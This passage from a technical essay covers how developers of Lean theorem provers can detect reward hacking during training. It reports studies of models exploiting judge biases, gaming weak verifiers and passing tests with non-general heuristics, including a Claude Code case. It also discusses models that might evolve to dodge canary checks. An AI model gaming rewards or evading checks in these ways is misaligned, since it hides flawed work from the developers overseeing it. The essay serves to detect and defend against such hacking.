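A learned judge is a weaker gold standard than a proof kernel. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a language model judge's scores, and they note that the true quality of an answer is usually unobservable in such training. To detect hacking, they added a bonus of up to 0.5 for a known shortcut, such as self-praise, and logged the judge's score with and without the bonus. They counted hacking as having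 started once both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers using the shortcut passed set thresholds. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

A language model still produced the score without the bonus, so that score may reflect the model's other biases. Some of the hacked models' scores also barely fell on a general benchmark graded by another language model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style raised those scores.

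Their results suggest that a prover developer should start watching for hacking early in training. Hacking began earlier when the shortcut tended to accompany good answers from the start of training. Closing subgoals accompanies proving theorems, so a model may learn to exploit partial credit early (derived here).

Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on the proof's style. Acceptance is also stronger evidence than passing a test suite, because an accepted proof covers every case of the formal statement, while tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Using Lean's result as a reference takes little extra computation, because the training pipeline already runs the check. At the speed Milikic and colleagues reported, scoring the 2,000 attempts in the invented example would take about 14 minutes per checkpoint (derived here).

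*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of a second, stricter check most clearly. Its models had to find a rule for which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak verifier accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains. A strict one renamed the trains and tested the answer again, so only rules passed. When a model was trained on the weak verifier, a gap between its scores on the two verifiers opened midway through training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero for an identical model trained on the strict verifier. The experiment covered only this kind of puzzle, but it supports re-checking accepted proofs and, where possible, training on the stricter check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the latter for Lean.

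### How many attempts a comparison takes

Success rates are hard to compare when success is rare. To detect a change from P₁ to P₂ with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

attempts at each checkpoint. The table applies this to a success rate that halves, with the scoring time at the speed Milikic and colleagues reported (derived here).

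| Success rate falls | Attempts per checkpoint | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 30% | 40 | 16 seconds |
| From 10% to 5% | 430 | 3 minutes |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 32 minutes |
| From 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 5.4 hours |

When proofs are rare, the developer needs enough attempts to expect about 47 accepted proofs from the better checkpoint. It is better to spread these attempts over many theorems, because making 470 attempts at each of ten gives little information about theorems outside the set.

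*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a coarse threshold, which takes fewer attempts to check. It counts a model as hacked if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if correctness falls below half the base model's rate (below about 6% in its experiments). Telling 12% from 6% takes about 350 attempts (derived here). Because the onset of hacking varied between runs, the paper judges a remedy by the share of runs that hacked.

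Auxiliary reward does most of its damage on theorems the model almost never proves, so a developer who monitors only medium-difficulty theorems to save attempts may not detect the damage until it spreads.

### Earlier signals

Measuring the average auxiliary reward among failed attempts takes fewer attempts than measuring the success rate. In the invented run, this average rises from 0.30 to 0.45 between steps 400 and 600, before success clearly falls. If the reward's standard deviation across failed attempts is 0.3, about 63 failed attempts per checkpoint are enough to detect that rise (derived here). But the average can also rise because the model is getting closer to real proofs and earning more partial credit, so the developer has to read some of the failed attempts to tell progress from divergence.

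A script can easily track proof length and count repeated tactics and claims that a proof states but never uses. Kim and Yun plotted length and entropy next to the two kinds of reward, but smoothed the curves with a factor of 0.99. A plain exponential average with that factor needs 69 logged points to show half of a sudden drop (derived here), so a developer should set alarms on unsmoothed values.

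*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that signals like these work only for weaknesses the developer already knows about. The survey also describes Evaluator Stress Tests, a method that alters a model's outputs and compares how much the score changes when formatting changes and when meaning is lost. A prover developer could do something similar before training by adding a trivial lemma to some failed attempts and recomputing their auxiliary reward. If the reward goes up, the prover can increase its reward by padding (derived here).

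Beigi and colleagues found a signal that preceded hacking. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the proxy tests but failed the gold tests, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the proxy tests would accept it and how it passed them. The share of programs on which the model's answers scored highly for all three questions reached 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, those with a high share reached a hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. However, the researchers did not choose the 0.35 threshold in advance, and they knew all the loopholes. A prover that writes only Lean code might not be able to answer such questions.

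EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would exploit a flawed test while exploits were still too rare to count. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits and used the opening words of the copy's reasoning to start the original model's reasoning. They counted the exploits that followed and weighted each by how likely the original model was to begin that way on its own.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
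|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were far too low, and the late ones were too high. The early estimates were low partly because most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits contained no reasoning about exploits, so a method that starts from such reasoning misses them.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated all six cases where the exploit rate would pass 10% from the ten where it would not. EleutherAI cautions that this prediction was too easy, because it mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The researchers also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The method needs existing examples of exploits, so it would not have helped with a flaw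 in Lean that nobody knew about.

### What checked success cannot see

Checked success can't detect gaming among accepted proofs. Suppose a developer gives a bonus for short proofs, but only when Lean accepts them. If the model learns to shorten its proofs, auxiliary reward rises while success stays flat, which looks like divergence even though the bonus is working as intended. If the model instead replaces readable arguments with a single opaque brute-force tactic, the same pattern appears (derived here). To tell these cases apart, the developer needs another measure, such as checking time or a reader's opinion. Readability has no formal check, so measuring it brings back the problems with human and learned judges.

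The training check and the stricter tool can also share an error. In programming, *EvilGenie* (2025) compares tests that a coding agent can see with held-out tests that it cannot. In three cases, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4 used a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general but passed both sets because the tests for that problem were poorly distributed. These were the only such cases on unambiguous problems. In Lean, two kernels with shared code can accept the same bad proof, and no kernel can detect that a theorem statement is a mistranslation. Held-out theorems from the same source as the training theorems are likely to contain the same kinds of mistranslation.

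### Theorems known to be false

Developers can test the check more directly with statements they know to be false. In a forum discussion among Lean users in May 2025, GasStationManager proposed mixing such statements into the training set as "canaries". If the check accepts a proof of one, it is faulty. A variant uses a statement and its negation, and raises an alarm if the model proves both. GasStationManager pointed out that the training pipelines of the time did not alert developers when a model broke the checker.

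A canary needs far fewer attempts than a comparison of success rates, because a single accepted proof of a false theorem is enough to reveal a problem. If a trick gets a bad proof past the check on 1% of attempts, 300 attempts at false theorems have a 95% chance of exposing it (derived here). Pairing statements with their negations also takes little extra work for developers who already train on both, as Goedel-Prover-V2's developers do.

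An alarm from a pair can come from a faulty statement rather than a faulty check. If the developer forms the negation by keeping the hypotheses and negating only the conclusion, a contradictory hypothesis makes both versions provable (derived here).

In the same thread, Jason Rute recalled that competitions for automated theorem provers begin with a soundness test of this kind, but he thought it harder to use with language models. A model may not try to prove something blatantly false, though it might try a less obviously false statement. He suggested that in DeepSeek's bad proofs, the model may have "thought" it was taking a legitimate step. Developers can partly meet this objection by making the false theorems look plausible, for example by changing one constant in a true theorem and having Lean verify a counterexample (derived here).

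The other objection, from GasStationManager, was that if developers discard every model a canary catches, they may be left with models that have "evolved" to avoid canaries. GasStationManager did not know whether this was realistic and asked reinforcement learning experts to comment, but nobody in the thread settled the question.

Suppose one model uses a trick on every hard statement, and another uses it only on statements that look true. Blatantly false canaries catch only the first model, so discarding it leaves the second. Penalising accepted canary proofs during training would favour the second behaviour even more strongly, because every update would teach the model to treat false-looking statements differently. A developer can avoid most of this by never training on the canary attempts, and by using each alarm to repair the check and then re-check every model's accepted proofs, including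 those from models that no canary caught (derived here).
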